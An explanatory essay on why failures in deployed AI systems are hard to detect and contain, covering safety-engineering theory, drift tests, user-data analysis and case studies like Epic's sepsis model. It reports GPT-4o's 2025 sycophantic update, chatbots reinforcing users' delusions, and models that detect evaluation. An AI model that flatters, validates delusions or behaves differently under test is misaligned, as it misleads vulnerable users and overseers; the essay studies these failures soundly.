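# Why failures in deployed AI systems are hard to detect and respond to

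## What a failure is when the risk lies outside the model

AI systems sort patients in emergency departments, screen loan applications, answer customers and write software. They sometimes fail, and an organisation that relies on one has to notice the failure, find its cause and stop the harm. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that this is hard to do because AI systems and the settings in which people use them are often complex. The warning is on the first page of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

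The same passage lists four sources of risk outside the technology: how people use a system, which other AI systems it interacts with, who operates it, and the social context around it. NIST says risk emerges when these combine with the technical parts. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

The 2023 passage lists the four sources but doesn't explain how they hide a failure. To explain that, we first have to separate two things that people usually treat as one when they talk about "the AI".

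### The model and the system

The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The AI system is the model together with the software around it, its tools and permissions, its data sources and the human procedures for using it. The developer builds the model. The deployer, often a different organisation, puts the system into use, and the operator is the person who runs it, supervises it or approves its outputs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also counts review processes and institutional incentives as part of the system. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model distinguishes one class of cases from another. The paper argues that such scores describe a component, and that a good score cannot establish that the whole system is safe.

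A failure is behaviour of the whole system that causes, or could cause, a loss that its owners or the public want to avoid. A system can fail in this sense even if none of its parts breaks.

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant. A nurse enters each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs on a form, a model rates the patient's urgency from one to five, and a second AI system allocates beds based on the ratings. The model cannot read an incomplete record, so the form fills any blank field with the patient's most recent value on file. Under hospital procedure, a nurse re-examines every patient rated four or five.

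One winter evening, a temporary nurse in a short-staffed department faces a long queue and skips a man's blood pressure, which the form treats as optional. The form fills in a normal reading from a check-up in the spring. The man is bleeding internally, and his real blood pressure is falling. The model rates him two, which is correct for the record it received. The bed system places him behind thirty others, no procedure requires a second look, and he collapses three hours later.

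Every part met its specification. The form sent no blanks, the model was as accurate as in testing, the bed system followed the ratings, and the nurses rechecked everyone they had to recheck. All four of NIST's sources of risk were also present: a shortcut in use, a second AI system downstream, an operator who did not know the form filled in values automatically, and a short-staffed evening unlike the test conditions. None of this would be visible in the model's score. If the hospital sees 2,000 patients a month, the form supplies an old blood pressure for 5% of them, and 2% of those are in real danger, then the flaw endangers two people a month. Even a perfect audit of the ratings would show accuracy falling by only a tenth of a percentage point.

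Engineers have traditionally judged a complicated system by examining its parts separately and combining the results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, lists the conditions for this to work. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops among them, and an analyst must be able to study their interactions two at a time. The triage model doesn't meet these conditions, because it behaves differently when a form feeds it old readings than it does on complete test records.

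The Mars Polar Lander, one of the handbook's real cases, did the same. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors on the legs registered touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off false signals. Engineers expected that, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software team had started the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program mistook the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a more mundane case from Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars on a ferry do. The devices worked, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had cleared the cars.

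### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow singled out two properties. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the first, interactive complexity, as the potential for unplanned interactions between components, which lead to sequences of events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The second, tight coupling, is a mechanical term for a link with "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in the essay *When Accidents Are Normal*), so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

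A system can have one of Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, without the other. The encyclopaedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives the dam as an example of a system that is tightly coupled but not complex. When part of a dam fails, people can see what has happened, though they may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can retract a mistaken decision. Perrow's properties match the two parts of NIST's complaint fairly well, since complexity makes a failure hard to detect and tight coupling leaves little time to respond.

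Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. Nobody saw what was going on until someone new arrived about two hours into the accident.

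Hospitals are the only health care organisations that combine the two properties, according to *Normal Accidents*, a note about the book on PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The triage assistant would add to both. The form's link to old records is an interaction that nobody planned for. The bed system acts on a rating within seconds, which removes the pause in which a nurse might have glanced at the man and disagreed.

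Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems of this kind, though Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. But even on Perrow's theory, accidents that arise purely from a system's structure are rare. *Accidents, Normal* classes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable, the result of large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. It also treats accidents caused by a component failure as vastly more frequent than structural ones. Many AI failures probably also have ordinary causes that somebody could have fixed, so a baffling interaction should not be the first explanation when an AI system does harm.

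### Safety as a control loop

Perrow's two properties help to pick out accident-prone systems. They are less use for finding the weak point in a particular one. Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, offers a tool for that by treating safety as a problem of control. (Leveson keeps the word "failure" for parts that break, and so contrasts control with failure; the broader definition above covers both.)

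The basic unit is a loop in which a controller, which may be a person or a machine, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller acts on a model of the process, which Leveson calls a process model or, in a person, a mental model. Accidents can occur when that model does not match reality. It may have been wrong from the start, or the feedback may be incorrect, missing or late.

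In the triage example, the assistant and the nurses are the controllers, a place in the queue is the control action, the patient's illness is the process, and the vital signs are the feedback. The feedback about the bleeding man was at first incorrect, because the reading was months old, and then missing, because nobody measured again. Everything the hospital did afterwards would have been reasonable if he had been stable.

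Control aims to keep the system out of hazards, which are states that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Here the hazard is that old readings reach the model, which happens on every busy shift. The patient is usually fine, so the hazard can last for months before anyone is harmed. The hospital has time to find it during those months, but very little reason to look for it.

Leveson's main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. A reaction started in hot spots that the reactor's few temperature sensors missed, and gas built up. An automatic protection system then closed to keep liquid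 out of the flare (the exhaust for waste gas), which trapped the gas. The operators saw alarms and swings in pressure but took them to be normal for a start-up. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. The reactor exploded even though the safety devices had all worked as designed.

### What AI adds to an old problem

Almost nothing described so far is specific to AI. Leveson points out that ordinary software also causes losses while doing exactly what its developers intended, and Kroll and colleagues hold that AI systems are not especially novel or resistant to assessment. NIST calls the risks of AI "in many ways unique". These positions are closer than they sound, because they largely concern different problems. Unsafe combinations of sound parts are an old problem, and safety engineers know a good deal about them. Much of NIST's list of measurement challenges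 concerns the added difficulty of checking a system whose central part, the model, has no complete specification.

In conventional software, an investigator can usually read the rule that produced an output. An AI model may contain billions or even trillions of what NIST calls decision points, and the rule isn't written in any of them. NIST also attributes the difficulty of understanding these systems to thin documentation and their inherent uncertainty. Deployers often buy the model, data or software from third parties, which makes failures harder to investigate because the developer may measure risk differently from the deployer or not disclose how it measured risk. Developers, in turn, often lack information about how customers may use a system, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the framework's opening chapter.

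Risk also comes from the gap between laboratory and real use. NIST's *Measure*, part of a practical companion to the framework, describes AI systems as brittle and says they do not transfer well outside their training environment. It also says collecting test data that reflects the full range of a system's operation is often difficult and sometimes impossible. Models have improved greatly since the framework appeared, and "brittle" is now too harsh a word for the best of them. The point about test data has aged better, since a far stronger model in the triage assistant would still have received a blood pressure reading from the spring.

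Even with good access, evaluators have no agreed way to measure risk. NIST finds no consensus on robust, verifiable methods, and warns that people can oversimplify or game the existing ones. Evaluators often lack a human baseline too, because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and do the same tasks differently. A hospital that never counted how often its nurses misjudged urgency cannot tell whether the assistant misjudges it more often.

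Several of these difficulties stem from a shortage of ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which someone can check an output. NIST notes that it may be unavailable or may not exist. If the man in the example had given up waiting and collapsed at home, the hospital might never have learned that the rating was wrong. Developers who lack ground truth tend to use a substitute, which can fail without anyone noticing. Kroll and colleagues cite a model for allocating care to high-risk patients that used the cost of past care to estimate medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Checking its predictions against costs would not have exposed the error.

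Conditions can also change after launch. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. If the hospital hires more temporary staff and blank fields become more common, the inputs have drifted. If a new virus makes a mild fever a warning sign, the inputs may look the same but mean something different. NIST lists drift among the reasons AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than ordinary software.

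None of this shows that a given system is dangerous. NIST says that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

### From signal to report

A failure does damage whether or not anyone notices, but it becomes an incident only when someone notices it and records it as an event. Six things have to happen for the hospital to learn from the bleeding man's case and protect the next patient.

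1. The failure produces a signal, such as a later blood-pressure reading that contradicts the rating, or a complaint from the man's family.
2. Someone detects the signal among all the patients who get worse while waiting for ordinary reasons.
3. Someone traces it to a cause, although the logs of the form, the model and the bed system each look normal.
4. Someone escalates it to a person with the authority to act.
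5. That person contains it, which means stopping further harm before anyone has repaired the cause, perhaps by switching off the automatic filling.
6. The hospital reports it to the vendor, to the patients affected and to others who run the same product.

An organisation can respond to a failure before it knows the cause. After three unexplained collapses in a week, a hospital would do better to suspend its AI assistant before looking for the cause. Under NIST's framework, organisations should follow and document a process for tracking, responding to and recovering from incidents, and should tell those concerned, including affected communities, about them. The framework sets out these outcomes but lets each organisation choose how to achieve them.

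A chain like this can lose many failures even when each step is fairly reliable. If every step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 53% of failures would get from signal to report. Before the Moerdijk explosion, the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions happened to prevent an explosion, but Moerdijk's hazard analysts still believed that the catalyst could not react. Leveson leaves open whether the incidents never entered Shell's safety records, whether nobody at Moerdijk checked the records, or whether someone checked and thought the incidents did not apply.

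## How users take a system beyond what was tested

NIST's list of risk sources begins with how people use a system. Before release, a developer can test only the uses it has thought of, and only as often as its budget allows. Users go beyond those tests in four ways.

In malicious use, someone wants to cause harm or get something the rules forbid. In the triage example, a patient might learn which symptoms earn a rating of four and report them to jump the queue. In improper use, someone breaks the instructions without intending harm, as when a nurse rates a child with a tool that the vendor cleared only for adults. The instructions don't cover unforeseen use, because nobody anticipated it. For example, the hospital's managers might start using the ratings to decide how many nurses to put on each shift. People can also use a system exactly as intended, but far more often or for far longer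 than anyone tested. After 200,000 patients, the assistant will have processed combinations of symptoms that no test set contained.

The right label depends on both what the user did and what the developer or deployer foresaw. The temporary nurse who skipped the blood pressure made improper use of the form if the hospital had told staff to always measure it, and unforeseen use if nobody had considered the question. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026) uses a taxonomy that separates failures of use, including malicious use, from failures of design, of development and evaluation, and of release. Unforeseen use involves both kinds of failure, since the user does something new and the developer has failed to test for it.

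Some use is never visible to the deployer. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that employees with approved AI tools may still put some questions to other services through their personal accounts.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), which is about 0.05 when *np* is 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

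If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower that upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

Some serious failures are rare enough for a small test to miss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. A tester who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47% chance of seeing none.

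Even the rule of three is too optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence than 10,000 different questions. Users also make requests unlike any in the test set. If 1% of uses are of a kind that nobody tested, and the system fails on 5% of those, then 100 million uses a day will produce 50,000 failures a day, even if the system passed every test.

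Failure rates can vary widely between uses. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A developer who tested mainly on programming would get a reassuring result but learn little about how the system handles relationship advice.

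The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when a user is malicious, because someone who finds one request in a million that gets past the safeguards can send it again or publish it. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Rao and colleagues point out that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can test a new version in conditions closer to real use by trying it on a small group of users. OpenAI did this before it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update still made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

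OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how that happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

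Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it.
- Some of the experts who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of OpenAI's required pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. When positive metrics conflicted with the testers' unease, OpenAI relied on the metrics.

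A larger A/B test would probably not have helped OpenAI, because the test measured whether users approved of the responses, and people tend to approve of flattery. More users would only have made the measure of approval more precise.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement. It watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the problem a big story and had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

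The update was at least partly in use for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. Neither account estimates how many people it harmed. This was a fairly easy case because the problem was visible in the responses and OpenAI could go back to an earlier version.

Users took ChatGPT beyond what was tested without misusing it. OpenAI says that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. A flattering tone that does little harm in an answer about a holiday itinerary is dangerous for someone who is deciding whether to stop taking their medication.

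Users notice some failures more easily than others. Li and colleagues gave 960 people in the United States scenarios of 12 kinds of failure. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in an output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those caused by earlier choices, such as how developers collect data. GPT-4o's new tone was easy to notice because everyone received it within two days. A change that builds up slowly in one person's conversation is harder to notice because that person has nothing to compare it with.

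### Long conversations

Much safety research on chatbots looks at single exchanges, according to *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in simulated conversations. Real use goes on for much longer. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure, even if the model's failure rate stays constant. If each reply independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a conversation of 100 replies would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure. In practice, replies aren't independent, because the model bases each one on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes. *AI Psychosis* describes how individually harmless replies can add up to a pattern that reinforces a delusion. A monitor that checks each reply separately would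 miss that pattern.

Several studies have found that models do worse as a conversation goes on. Task performance drops by 39% on average when the instructions arrive over several messages, according to a 2025 result that *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites. *EUDAIMONIA* also draws on real ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply broke no requirements but a later one did. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell as simulated users kept pursuing the same harmful goal, though the experiment could not separate the effect of length from the effect of what the two sides had already said.

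The most carefully controlled evidence comes from *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots on simulated users with delusions. A language model played 30 fictional users in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each. These users were based on 40 real case reports of chatbots that had reinforced delusions. The user's distress grew over each conversation, and in the last four turns they spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others. Each delusional conversation had a matched control in which the user showed the same distress without the delusion.

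In the delusional conversations, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller models. In the controls, where users were distressed but not delusional, every model stayed below 6%, so a developer who had tested only with such users would have passed all six.

The delusions also cut the rate at which models pointed users towards professional or social support by a factor of up to 4.5, even though the models recognised the distress about as often as before. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not fix this. Telling it to look for delusions and giving it explicit guidance on how to respond worked better, but did not fully restore the original rate.

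The users were simulated, and another model scored the replies, although human raters agreed fairly well with its safety scores. The experiment isolates the effect of delusion, not length. The gap between the models is encouraging because it suggests that long, distressed conversations don't have to end this way.

Evidence from real users is less controlled. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate reality distortion in each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In most groups of conversations rated moderate or severe, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Typically the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer.

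The study also found that some users relied on the system emotionally. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. In one group of heavily reliant users, conversations ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, and people asked about matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from users whose other sources of support had collapsed.

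The 0.076% figure is better supported than the finding about escalation, which relies on machine-written summaries of groups of conversations. The figure comes from ratings of individual conversations. In a validation set, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error can turn a moderate rating into a severe one. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not detect a dependence that built up over months of short chats.

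User ratings would not have revealed the problem. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, because a person who believes something false has no reason to complain about it. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that were not their own, and those users often expressed regret.

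Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found about 38,000 conversations, in a sample of a million, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations in which users applied similar pressure. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, though Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from that training.

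### What Clio can see

That study was possible because Anthropic can analyse how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It does this with a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). A model first records certain features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

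Users' requests differ from those in the test set, and Clio addresses this problem by starting from what users actually do. It can also find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. For safety work of this kind, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of staff can trace results back to accounts.

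Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to three outside research groups in a pilot. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that one group, at Stanford University, had found people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. If the finding is right, tests based on that earlier research would have covered too little high-stakes use.

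The results of using Claude to analyze conversations may depend on how researchers word their question. Claude must answer the question for every conversation, and nobody can read the conversations to check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a sedentary hobby. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic dropped one question from another research group's results because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. It also warns against using the categories to measure how common a harm is.

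Clio's privacy protections are also disputed. Outside testers commissioned by Anthropic could not identify any users from the pilot's results, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections like these are not enough without formal guarantees. Stronger protection tends to remove detail, which makes the tool less useful for finding failures.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can also miss a single case of extreme misuse, which may be the most serious failure. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot definitively establish what a user intended. For example, an accountant at a supplier that has changed banks and a fraudster posing as that accountant could use exactly the same words to request a polite email asking for payments to go to a new account. The conversation doesn't show whether the account belongs to the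 supplier. A user can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them to different companies' models, so that no company sees the whole project.

The right response depends on why the user went beyond what was tested. Anthropic might ban a fraudster, write clearer instructions for someone who has misunderstood the product, and build new tests for a use it had not foreseen. It does not penalise accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's groups. Authorised staff review suspicious ones first, but they see only what the user typed. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, to learn what they did next. That could reveal much about ordinary and unforeseen use, but a fraudster is unlikely to answer honestly.

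## How the place of deployment changes performance

An AI system can also fail after moving to a new setting, even if nobody changes the model and everyone uses it as intended. Suppose the triage assistant works well in a city hospital, and a hospital in a seaside retirement town buys it. The patients there are older. The nurses take temperatures under the arm instead of in the ear, which gives lower readings. At night, one nurse re-examines the patients rated four or five, a job that three nurses share in the city. The hospital's funding depends on short waits, so staff have a reason to skip optional fields. In winter, people arrive with cold hands, which makes the fingertip oxygen sensor less reliable.

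The staffing difference can cause harm even if every rating is right. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, note that technically correct recommendations may still hurt patients if they send more people for follow-up than the service can handle. If the assistant correctly rates 12 patients an hour at four or five, and the nurse can re-examine only eight, the queue grows by four people an hour. The other differences affect the data that reach the model, or what those data mean.

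### Two kinds of shift

Let *x* be a patient's inputs, such as age and temperature, and *y* the correct answer, here whether the patient needs urgent care. P(*x*) is how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(*y*|*x*), the probability of *y* given *x*, is how often patients with those inputs need urgent care. Their product is the probability of each combination of inputs and answer, so a new setting can differ from the old one in P(*x*), in P(*y*|*x*) or in both.

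A change in P(*x*) can lower overall accuracy even if the model's accuracy on each type of patient stays the same. If the assistant is right about 95% of patients under 60 and 80% of older patients, its overall accuracy is 92% in the city, where 80% of patients are under 60. In the seaside town, where only 10% are under 60, it is 81.5%.

A change in P(*y*|*x*), often called concept drift, means that the same inputs now call for a different answer. For example, a reading of 37.5°C under the arm indicates a higher fever than the same reading in the ear, so more of the patients with that reading are seriously ill. Switching from ear to underarm thermometers also changes P(*x*), because readings are lower overall. Moving a real system to a new place often changes both.

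### A drift test on twenty patients

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to check for a shift in a single input. It compares two samples and measures how far apart their distributions are. Take the ages of ten patients from each hospital:

- City: 22, 27, 31, 34, 38, 45, 52, 58, 67, 74
- Seaside: 47, 61, 64, 66, 69, 71, 76, 79, 83, 88

For each age in the data, work out what share of each sample is that old or younger, and take the difference. These are some of the results:

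| Age | City patients this age or younger | Seaside patients this age or younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| 52 | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| 58 | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| 67 | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| 74 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

The test uses only the largest gap, which is 70 points, at age 58, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. If both samples came from the same population, every way of splitting these 20 ages into two groups of ten would be equally likely. Of the 184,756 possible splits, 2,280 (1.2%) give a gap of at least 70 points. This is well below the usual cut-off of 5%, so the result counts as evidence of a shift.

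The test does not show whether the shift matters. With 10,000 patients from each hospital, a gap of about two percentage points would pass the same cut-off. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant and none of the results mattered in practice.

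The opposite error, in which the test misses a real failure, is worse. Suppose a new virus reaches the city. As before, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a mild fever, but 30 of those 100 now need urgent care, up from two. The assistant still gives all 100 a low rating, so it misses 30 urgent patients instead of two. The distribution of temperatures hasn't changed, so the test finds no gap apart from chance variation.

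A better test would not help if it also used only the inputs, because the virus changed *y* but not the distribution of *x*. Monitoring the model's ratings or confidence would not help either. The model calculates both from *x*, so their distributions also stay the same.

Two experiments show how large such a hidden failure can be. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a drift detector for models that make predictions from tabular data. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new cases while staying correct on old ones. This is easier when the new cases are unlike the old, so easy retraining is a sign of drift. The researchers then kept the inputs of ten datasets fixed and scrambled the correct answers. The models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine datasets the detector's results were about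 the same as with no shift. On the tenth, the sampling method had slightly altered the inputs, and the detector picked up that change.

Solozobov ran a similar experiment on 1.37 million loans, with four monitors that tracked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, all four readings stayed exactly the same. The researchers held the inputs fixed in both experiments, so neither could have come out very differently. In practice, a new virus would probably also bring in more patients with fevers, and an input test might catch that increase.

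Researchers are also trying to build detectors that ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports low false-alarm rates for one such method, tested partly on hospital data. Such detectors are still hard to build. In one fixed configuration, the 2026 detector raised an alarm on about half of harmless shifts. Adding a check on the model's confidence cut that rate to 17% and lowered the detection of harmful shifts only from 80% to 77%, but the check would fail if the model were overconfident.

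### Late, missing and altered answers

The reliable way to detect a change in P(*y*|*x*) is to compare outputs with ground truth, but ground truth often arrives late. According to Solozobov, a bank may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and a consumer lender 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower has repaid. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a day and waits a year for results will have made another 365,000 loans by then.

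For some predictions, the correct answer never becomes known. A lender, for example, cannot observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Rao and colleagues note that evaluators of text written by a language model often cannot reliably tell whether an output is correct if they lack a good reference set. Organisations can pay experts to label a sample, or generate substitute labels from rules and other models, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests. Substitute labels are cheaper, but they can be wrong in the same cases as the model.

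People can also change the predicted outcome by acting on the prediction. Suppose the assistant flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would become seriously ill, as would 20 of the 900 it did not flag. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 40%, and it catches 40 of the 60 real cases. If nurses treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of the 40 illnesses, the hospital will record only 10 illnesses among the flagged patients and 30 in all. Precision will then appear to be 10%, and the assistant will appear to have caught 10 of 30 cases. If the nurses prevented all 40, every alarm would appear to be false.

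Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital could abandon an effective model for this reason. They propose a correction:

true precision = observed precision − (effect of the model on the illness rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model flagged 10% of patients and lowered the illness rate from 6% to 3%, an effect of −3 percentage points. The correction gives the true figure, 10% + 30% = 40%.

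A hospital can't observe the 6%, so it has to estimate how much the treatment helped. The estimate is right only if the analysts have accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, and nobody can test whether they have. Ansari and colleagues recovered the true figures in simulations, but their method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. A hospital could instead withhold the predictions for a random group of patients and track their outcomes. This gives data that the predictions haven't influenced, but it may put those patients at risk once staff have come to rely on the system.

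### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that warned hospital staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients.

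The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the model's AUC as 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

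Part of the gap between these results and Epic's own came from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria from US health agencies. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic used billing codes, which hospitals write to get paid. The researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that these codes were too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

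In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, which lacked local tuning, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That spread is fairly direct evidence that a model's performance depends on where it is deployed.

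Local tuning did not remove the differences. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The University of Michigan had to set this threshold at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%.

Even the 60% overstates the share of cases the model caught, because it leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The number of patients affected depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test. The study excluded cases that met the sepsis criteria in that window, which made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's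 cases.

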